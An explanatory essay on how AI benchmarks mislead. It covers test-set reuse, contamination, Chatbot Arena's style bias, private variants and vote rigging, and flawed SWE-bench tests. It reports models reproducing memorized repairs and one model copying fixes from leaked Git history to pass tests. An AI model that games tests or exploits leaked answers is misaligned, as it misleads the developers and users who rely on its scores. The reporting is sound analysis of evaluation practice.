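The organizers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with others' and asked it not to submit anything for 12 months. The team apologized for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper. Baidu then dismissed a scientist it held responsible, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*.

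The organizers described two advantages that a team gains from extra submissions. It can pick the luckiest of many similar programs, which the organizers thought gave "a small but potentially significant advantage", and it can use the test results to decide which methods to develop further. Both are more ordinary than the majority-vote attack, and nobody accused the team of anything like that.

The first advantage has a rough upper limit. The test had 100,000 images, so luck typically moves an error rate near 4.6% by about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 programs were equally good and their luck were independent, the best scorer would look about 0.18 points better than it was, which is less than Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. Programs from one team fail on many of the same pictures, so the true gain from picking the luckiest was probably well below 0.18 points.

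Earlier in the year Baidu had reported an error of 5.98%, and luck of this kind cannot explain an improvement of 1.4 points. Most of that improvement was probably real. But the second advantage has no such limit, and even a small benefit from it could have decided first place in a contest this close.

### How much overfitting people found when they looked

Baidu's case and the majority-vote attack suggest that a test set should become less reliable as researchers reuse it. By the late 2010s, researchers had used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, for most of a decade. Thousands of papers had reported scores on the same test images. If this reuse had made the tests unreliable, models with higher scores would have done no better on new images.

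In 2019 Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar checked this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took pictures from the original sources, followed the original procedures for choosing and cleaning them as closely as they could, and tested a wide range of existing models on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

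These drops are large, but the pattern across models is evidence against overfitting. The order of the models stayed almost the same, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The later, higher-scoring models generally lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if developers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, because they came after the most reuse.

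The four researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. One of their checks supports this, because the models scored slightly higher than on the original test when the researchers selected new ImageNet pictures that human checkers had agreed on most often. A modest change in how people choose the pictures can move every score by ten points or more, which is a good reason not to read much into an accuracy figure alone.

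Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because it splits the public and private labels at random, so neither part should be harder. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. For competitions scored by accuracy, they looked first at all submissions and then at the top tenth, where overfitting should be worst. They also calculated how large a gap between the two scores chance alone would produce.

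They found little overfitting, usually less than 1 percentage point of accuracy even among the best submissions. A few competitions had larger gaps, and most of those had an obvious defect. One used brain recordings from seven people and divided the labels by person instead of at random. Another had only 400 public and 100 private examples.

One competition on predicting voting outcomes drew 35,247 submissions, scored on a public set of 696 examples. A single attacker with that many tries could have recovered nearly every public label. Roelofs and colleagues do not list the competition among the outliers, but with so few examples, chance moves a score by nearly 2 points, so a little overfitting would be hard to detect.

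Blum and Hardt had already offered an explanation. People who use the test only to check whether their latest program clearly beats their previous best, and ignore small changes in score, are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. The attack is possible, but someone has to carry it out deliberately.

Roelofs and colleagues go further and question whether limits on resubmission make results more reliable. Their doubt seems too strong to serve as advice to organizers. Kaggle awards prizes by private leaderboard score, so a competitor who overfits the public leaderboard gains nothing and may lose the prize. Many AI benchmarks have no private part, and a company can announce its public score the same day. The rebuilt ImageNet test is better evidence for that situation, since researchers had strong incentives to raise their scores on the old test and the models' ranking still held on the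 new one. But it covers published models, most of them from people who shared their methods and expected others to build on them.

### Sound rankings and unsound scores

Hardt concludes from this work that model rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. He sets out this conclusion in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet, which in turn largely matches their order on many other datasets.

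The most demanding test of this used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material. Its makers matched ImageNet in size but tried to make the dataset as different as possible in other ways. They then trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt infers that benchmarks are scientifically useful mainly for ranking models, rather than for measuring any one of them.

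This fits how engineers used the tests. They wanted to know which of two designs to develop, and the ranking is enough to decide that. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* similarly distinguishes between a benchmark as a compass that shows developers which direction is better and one as a certificate that a system works. A buyer usually wants the certificate. If a program's error might be 5% on one set of pictures and 17% on the next, knowing that it beats its rivals doesn't help someone who needs an error below 5%.

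The conclusion also rests on narrower evidence than it may seem to. In the ImageNet years, everyone trained models on the same data for the same task, or the models could be retrained that way, as they were for ImageNot. The designs they compared often differed widely in quality. Rankings are less reliable when they depend on small differences near the top, as the ranking of Baidu over Google illustrates, or when they average many tasks. Hardt notes that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the leading ones. The more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the combined ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

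### Language models and practice for the test

A common training set protected the older rankings, but language model developers each choose their own training material and seldom disclose all of it. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of a difference in score comes from a better model and how much from training that better prepared it for the test. In the extreme case, the model has memorized the answers, as happened with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

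In 2024 the data company Scale AI tested whether language models had memorized answers to GSM8K, a set of school math word problems that had become a standard test for them after 2021. It built a new version of the test, as others had done with ImageNet. The new set, GSM1k, has about 1,200 problems that people wrote without help from AI. They match the originals in the number of steps and in how often humans solved them.

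Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and in several model families almost every size showed a drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems. The leading models of the time showed hardly any drop, and even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen. Contamination had inflated some scores, but it could not account for most of the progress on that test. These models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about any current system.

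However, a rebuilt test cannot expose every kind of preparation. A developer can train a model on thousands of other school word problems, none of them from the test, and the model will still do better on the new questions. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt called this "training on the test task" and tried to measure how much it mattered.

One study compared 56 language models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, most of them at college level. It split the models into those trained before and after November 2023. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The usual interpretation would be that developers had learned to get more from the same computing power.

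The three researchers then gave every model the same additional training on material for the task, enough that earlier differences in training should no longer matter, and ran the tests again. The newer models lost their advantage. The older models could apparently learn the task just as well, but had been trained on it less.

Whether the 7 and 19 points were progress depends on the question, much as the gain on matrix300 depended on the customer. A person who wanted school mathematics problems solved in 2024 was better off with the newer model, since few users retrain a model before using it. A researcher who wanted to know whether a new design or a new mixture of training data was better would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the gains. The comparison also held computing power fixed, and developers were using far more of it by 2024, so the best model of 2024 may still have been better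 than the best of 2022.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the adjustment into a general procedure. Existing benchmarks often rank the same models in contradictory ways, even when they are supposed to measure similar skills. The rankings agree much better if every model gets the same training for a benchmark before being tested on it. This makes the comparison more like those of the ImageNet years, when everyone had prepared from the same material.

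The procedure measures a model's potential after training, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and a customer may care more about the product as delivered. It also requires somebody to retrain every model on the list. For models with downloadable weights, that only costs money, but the makers of the leading closed models would have to cooperate. Keeping the test questions secret, as several current leaderboards do, requires less cooperation from them but doesn't correct for practice on similar questions.

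In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published in October, Hardt (2026) still treats rankings as the main product of benchmarks. He adds that benchmarks now influence how developers train language models, which makes the models harder to compare directly. The introduction to a Quanta Magazine interview that month, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), summarizes his view of current benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

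Retraining every model before the test addresses unequal preparation. Hardt is less hopeful about a second problem, that researchers are running out of ways to test models that know more than the people marking them. One response is to have AI models mark the answers, but they tend to favor their own output. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a small number of answers marked by experts. However, Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the one marking it, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of expert-marked answers. An organizer with 500 expert-marked answers gets at most the precision of 1,000, however many answers the AI marks.

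## Chatbot Arena: a ranking of chatbots by public vote

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask whatever they like, compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started it in 2023. They renamed it LMArena and later Arena, and it is now a company. Willison noted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were by then judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

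### From votes to a rating

A visitor sees the two models' names only after voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed do not affect the ranking. Because visitors write new questions every day, a developer cannot simply train a model to memorize the test.

A model's plain share of wins would be misleading, since it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles chess ratings. It assigns each chatbot a positive strength π, and assumes that the probability of chatbot i beating chatbot j is

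P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

If one chatbot has strength 3 and another has strength 1, the stronger one should win 75% of their battles. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two chatbots can be compared even if they have never battled each other, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

The published score is a logarithm of the strength, on the scale that chess players use, where 400 points mean ten times the strength. If d is the gap between two scores, the higher-rated model's expected win rate is

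1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |

When one model leads another by 100 points, the weaker model still wins more than a third of the time. With a lead of 10 points, the stronger model wins only slightly more than half the time, and luck can easily produce a lead that small. Between evenly matched models, a change of one percentage point in win rate changes the score by about 7 points. With 1,000 votes, luck typically moves the win rate by 1.6 percentage points and the score by about 11 points. With 3,000 votes, it moves the score by about 6 points. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst positions the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores.

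### What voters reward

A vote records which answer a visitor preferred, and that may not be the more accurate one. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may have to judge the two answers mostly by appearance.

In 2024 users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, measured how much of a model's score came from presentation. LMSYS added four features to the calculation: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the feature is based on

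(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

so that 40 words against 20 counts as a much bigger difference than 520 against 500. The calculation then estimates the effect of each feature together with the strength of each model. A model that wins mainly because it writes at length loses credit for that.

Length had a much larger effect than the other three features. Its coefficient was 0.249, while the next largest, for lists, was 0.031. If LMSYS scaled the features in the usual way, making an answer one standard deviation longer would raise its chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%, equivalent to about 43 rating points. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, dropped from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

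The calculation can overcorrect by treating part of a real advantage as style. LMSYS concedes that longer answers may also be better, for instance when a model explains its reasoning and is therefore more likely to be right. Only an experiment that varied length while keeping the content the same could separate the effects of length and quality, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

Tone also affects votes, though probably less than the raw figures suggest. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the models that gave them may also have been better or wordier. When the calculation included length and formatting, tone had a much smaller effect than length, and emojis had almost none.

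The style correction has since become standard, though an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* mentions the search ranking as an exception. In May 2026 Arena corrected for two more biases, which it had found in battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. Voters there favored the answer on the left, and favored models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to.

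### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces, cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" that was not the version people could download. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that score put Maverick in second place.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder (2025) observed that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". The site then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

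The fall of 30 places may make the difference look larger than it was. The Decoder pointed out that many models' scores were nearly equal, and that an older Qwen model ranked above the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Meta also hadn't clearly broken a rule. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled this one experimental. But Meta had not explained that the result did not apply to the free model. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

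The score of 1417 may have been a fair measure of how much voters liked the experimental version, but it did not measure the other model, which people could download. Chen and colleagues found that the experimental version ranked lower when they corrected for style and tone, so presentation explains part of its appeal.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Meta had tested many versions before choosing one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta variants on the main site leading up to Llama 4, and 16 more on the Arena's ranking for models that interpret images. They found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Developers could test such variants under code names and publish only the scores they liked.

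Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on the site. The others came from institutions including Princeton, Stanford and MIT. The paper discloses this interest and says the study grew out of Cohere's experience of submitting models. The researchers combined records of 2 million battles with about 5,800 that they collected themselves in early 2025, partly to find out who had made the code-named models.

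If all 27 variants were equally good, the best score would be, on average, about 2 standard deviations above their true level. If chance gave the scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the developer would publish a score about 20 points too high.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains from a simulation: about 100 points from ten variants in its summary of results, but about 50 points from 20 variants in its main text. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and that the true gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough error calculated above implies a gain of about 14 points in that case, so Arena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27, more than twice the spread expected from chance with 1,000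 votes.

But developers don't usually test identical models. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22, and the best of 27 lies about 45 points above the average. The share of that lead that is real is, on average,

20² / (20² + 10²) = 80%

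The developer has therefore found a variant about 36 points better than its average variant, but the winner's score is about 9 points too high. This false gain is less than half of what it was with equal variants, because luck has less influence on which variant wins. Arena argues similarly in its reply that its tests help developers find their best models, and that this is good.

However, "better" here means only that voters would keep preferring the chosen variant. If the variants differ mainly in how long and cheerful their answers are, the developer has selected for length and cheerfulness. Fresh votes remove the noise but not this test-specific gain, so Arena's further claim that any sizable boost must come from "substantial model improvements" doesn't follow.

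Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real site. They submitted the same small Cohere model twice, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlap. This is true, and it is consistent with the researchers' point, since luck alone was enough to move a model several places. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is slightly larger than luck would usually produce, so some of it probably reflected a real difference between the variants.

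New votes after a model's release dilute the effect of lucky earlier votes. If a score is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 3,000 votes reduce the expected error to 5 points, but by then the developer has already announced the model's launch-day rank.

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was a secret privilege. In March 2024, LMSYS had published rules that let developers test unreleased models anonymously (LMSYS, 2024). Arena cited those rules and added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants. This suggests that the old rules had not made this explicit, and a small laboratory could easily have missed it.

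### Who gets the votes and the questions

A developer that runs its own model on the site sees every question visitors ask that model, so it gets more data as well as more votes when the model appears more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. On some days a single model from one of these companies took part in 34% of battles, while no model from the startup Reka ever took part in more than 3.3%.

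Arena disputed the figures for open models, which it defines as models whose weights anyone can download. It put their share at 40.9% and accused Singh and colleagues of counting only 8.8%. The two sides differ mostly over which models count as open. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those that release their weights under more restrictive terms, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena explained the uneven appearances by saying that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of these models.

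Old questions are useful to a developer because visitors ask some of them again. Of the questions in Cohere's records from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, using training data that was 0%, 30% or 70% material from the site. They then compared each copy with a Meta model of similar size on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

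| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The "112%" gain that people often quote from this work is the relative increase in win rate on ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It does not measure the effect of testing private variants, and it does not mean that a Chatbot Arena score would double.

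Arena objected that ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the site's. But that correlation comes from models in general and might be weaker for a model trained specifically on the site's material. The experiment does show that such training helps a small model a lot with this kind of question.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the gain is useless elsewhere. Singh and colleagues infer this from a slight fall in MMLU scores, but there is little reason to expect practice at answering chat requests to improve a model's knowledge of college subjects. A better check would have tested the trained model on requests from people who had never visited the site. If it also did better on those, the gain would be ordinary progress at being a chatbot.

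### Models that disappear

A model's score becomes out of date when the model stops appearing in battles, because the public's questions change. For example, questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The site had withdrawn 80% of proprietary models and between 88% and 89% of open ones.

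Withdrawals can also distort the scores of the models that remain. The Bradley-Terry calculation assumes that each model has one strength that applies to every question. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the researchers gave one model a 90% chance of beating another on the first kind and a 20% chance on the second. When they withdrew the model that usually lost on the first kind before the second kind became common, the final order of all four changed. They chose extreme numbers, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how much it affected the real ranking. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

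### Rigged votes

Anyone can vote, so someone could vote dishonestly to promote a favorite model. The main safeguard is hiding the models' names, but voters can recognize a model by patterns in its answers. In 2025 Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues, some of them from the site's own team, tested this kind of manipulation on an offline copy of the site. They estimated that about a thousand votes could alter the ranking if the site had no defenses. Rui Min and colleagues, using about 1.7 million past votes, found that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a chosen model's rank.

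These numbers are small because the scores are close together. A model with 3,000 votes and an even record needs only about 90 extra wins to gain 10 points, which can be worth several places. A model with 30,000 votes needs about 900, so scores based on more votes are harder to move.

Huang and colleagues worked with the site on defenses such as logins, limits on how fast one person can vote, and software that detects automated or suspicious voting. In July 2025 Arena strengthened a filter that discards conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its name. These conversations accounted for fewer than 4% of votes. In September it began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, but it has not said how many votes this removes. Such filters make rigging harder, but a patient attacker who votes honestly most of the time would be hard to distinguish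 from an ordinary visitor with strong preferences.

### The rules and the company in late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's rules in force in October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopt one fully and another in part.

| Recommendation | Rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers see private results and may withdraw a variant |
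| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as the system allows |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota |
| Choose models for battles so as to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The site has dealt with luck more thoroughly than with selection. If a developer tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. An earlier LMArena policy required 2,000 fresh votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The current rule applies to every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

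Arena has also closed the loophole that Meta used. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

Criticism has not hurt the company's business. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported annualized revenue of $100 million from paid evaluations. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Developers still submit their leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra joined the text ranking in November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*.

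Some of Arena's paying customers are laboratories that it ranks. That doesn't mean anyone can buy a higher score, and Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can check. But laboratories value private feedback on unreleased models more if they can withhold bad results, so Arena has a commercial reason not to adopt the researchers' first recommendation.

Arena has also begun to rely less on votes. In October it introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks agents by how often they take unauthorized actions, attribute things to the wrong source or falsely report finishing a task. Since July its AutoEval system has provided launch-day scores from an AI model trained on millions of past votes. Arena reports that these scores correlate at more than 0.98 with later scores from human votes, and that when two models are more than 10 points apart, the system picks the better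 one more than 90% of the time.

Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models from a large pool before voters test them fully. A developer that did this could compare hundreds of variants in the time it once took to compare a few. It would find better models if the variants differed in quality, but if they differed mainly in style, it would find more ingratiating ones.

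## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test that OpenAI curated and later stopped using

Code seems easier to judge than conversation because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. Researchers built SWE-bench on this idea in 2023. Its tasks are real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and automated tests check each fix. SWE-bench Verified, a version curated by OpenAI, became the standard measure of AI coding after August 2024, and developers quoted their scores on it when they launched new models. OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores in February 2026.

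### How a repair becomes a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub. A user who finds a fault describes it there in a post called an issue. Somebody then proposes a change to the code and usually adds tests for it. The project's maintainers, who control what goes into the code, decide whether to merge the change. SWE-bench turns a merged repair into a task as follows:

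1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the repair.
2. It edits the code without seeing the tests.
3. The scorer runs tests that failed on the old code and passed after the human repair, to check that the fault is gone. It also runs tests that passed both before and after, to check that the edit broke nothing else.
4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

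These tests are a weak point because people wrote them to check one particular repair, not to judge other ways of fixing the fault. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user complained that the library ignored a setting called "copy". In a discussion that the model cannot see, the developers decided to keep ignoring the setting and to warn users that it would be removed. The hidden test checks for the exact wording of that warning.

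To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid repair. OpenAI dropped a task if even one of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or if they reported another serious problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained.

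OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 16% of those in the original SWE-bench. The difference comes only from the change of tasks. Verified has a smaller share of long tasks, which explains part of the rise. But success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had mainly removed impossible tasks.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

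By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

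In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were so narrow that they rejected working repairs. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for a diagram program to read the type labels that programmers attach to variables. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original developer chose and that does not appear in the issue. A working solution that uses any other name fails at the import, before the tests have checked anything.

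In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. In one case, a developer on the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues with one change, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure applies only to hard tasks and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. Epoch AI, a research group, had judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low. The two findings are compatible because flawed tasks are concentrated among those that models still fail. When the best models solved a third of the tasks, most of their failures were on sound ones. But if no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above 80.9%. The benchmark could still distinguish a model at 40% from one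 at 60%, but differences between the leaders had become almost meaningless.

### Memorized repairs

OpenAI first noticed contamination when models passed some of the flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. A parameter of that name appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning, with the comment "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and the model then added it. Django had introduced the parameter in version 4.1.

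Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months. This doesn't show that the rise came from memory, because earlier models may also have solved some of these tasks from memory, and the model may have solved a few of the 31 by guessing well.

OpenAI then looked for memorized repairs more systematically. For every task, it had GPT-5 question another model for up to 15 turns to find out what that model had memorized. GPT-5 could see the correct repair, so a separate AI model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models questioned, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced repairs or details of the task text for at least some tasks.

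Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 got a hint that Django should not query its database when the username is missing, and wrote the exact two-line repair. A good programmer could have guessed most of that, but the repair also covers a missing password, which the hint did not mention. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but those lines were in Astropy until the repair deleted them, so the model may have learned them from the project's code in general. Google's Gemini 3 Flash provides the most convincing example. It was given only the task's identification number and produced details of the description, the corrected line and that line's position in the file.

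OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark in training, and urged other developers to stop reporting them too. The evidence supports that conclusion for the last few points of improvement, but OpenAI did not say how many tasks the models had memorized or how much memorization raised their scores. OpenAI had already warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

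### IQuest-Coder-V1 and the stored history

A model that has not memorized a repair may still find it during the test. SWE-bench gives the model a copy of the project along with its history in Git, a program that stores past versions of the code. The history should end just before the repair, but in older copies of the test environment it included the repair, which a model could display with a single command.

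The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of open models with up to 40 billion parameters, first reported a score of 81.4%. According to the technical review *IQuest-Coder-V1*, they had used an outdated environment that let the model read the repository's later history. Outsiders found the model copying from that history in run records the team had published. The developers reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%, the figure in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

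The correction removed 26 tasks out of 500, so most of the score remained. But the original figure would have put a fairly small open model ahead of every system in the team's own comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%. The corrected figure puts it level with Gemini 3 Pro and just behind GPT-5.1. Even the corrected figure may overstate the model's ability. On the first version of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, the same IQuest model beat GPT-5.1 by 51.3% to 35.0%, but on the newer version it lost by 33.0% to 47.6%. This is consistent with the developers having tuned the model to older tests, though one pair of results is weak evidence.

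### What maintainers would accept

A project can reject a repair even if it passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates how often this happens. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written repairs for 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The repairs came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, and all but 31 had passed the tests.

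Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, while the maintainers would have merged their repairs on about 21%. METR's adjustment reduces the gap from 35 points to 24. Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or failed to solve the problem. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had already found in *UTBoost* that the projects' own tests often miss such failures, and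 researchers have passed SWE-bench tasks without repairing anything.

METR also checked for the opposite error, in which the tests reject a repair that a maintainer would have merged, and found it on only one of 27 tasks. Different tasks and standards could explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing and asked whether a repair could work and still fail the tests, while METR's maintainers wanted more than a working repair.

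The models were at a disadvantage in that they had one attempt each, whereas the human fixes had already been reviewed and revised. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks that better instructions might fix many of the problems. But the study does show that a score of 60% did not mean a model could resolve 60% of a project's issues on its own.

### SWE-bench Pro

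When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro* explains how Scale tried to avoid the older benchmark's faults. Scale took the public tasks from projects whose licenses require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, hoping this would deter AI developers from training on the code. Its experts added missing details to issues that were too vague.

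The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* warned against the new benchmark. The same page reports one person's audit of the full set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. In May 2026, Datacurve had an AI judge check repairs for 30 randomly chosen tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct repairs and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. Datacurve is not neutral, since it makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE.

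OpenAI reached a similar result in its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was unsound and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8.

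These audits imply a rough ceiling on the score a model can earn honestly. The agents found that 4.1% of the tasks had tests that checked too little, which makes a task easier. That leaves about 23% with flaws that make a task harder, so a model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 77%. Datacurve's figures suggest almost the same limit, because a scorer that rejects 24% of correct repairs would give a perfect model 76%. The best reported score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement, and Datacurve's sample was small, but scores above the high 70s deserved scrutiny.

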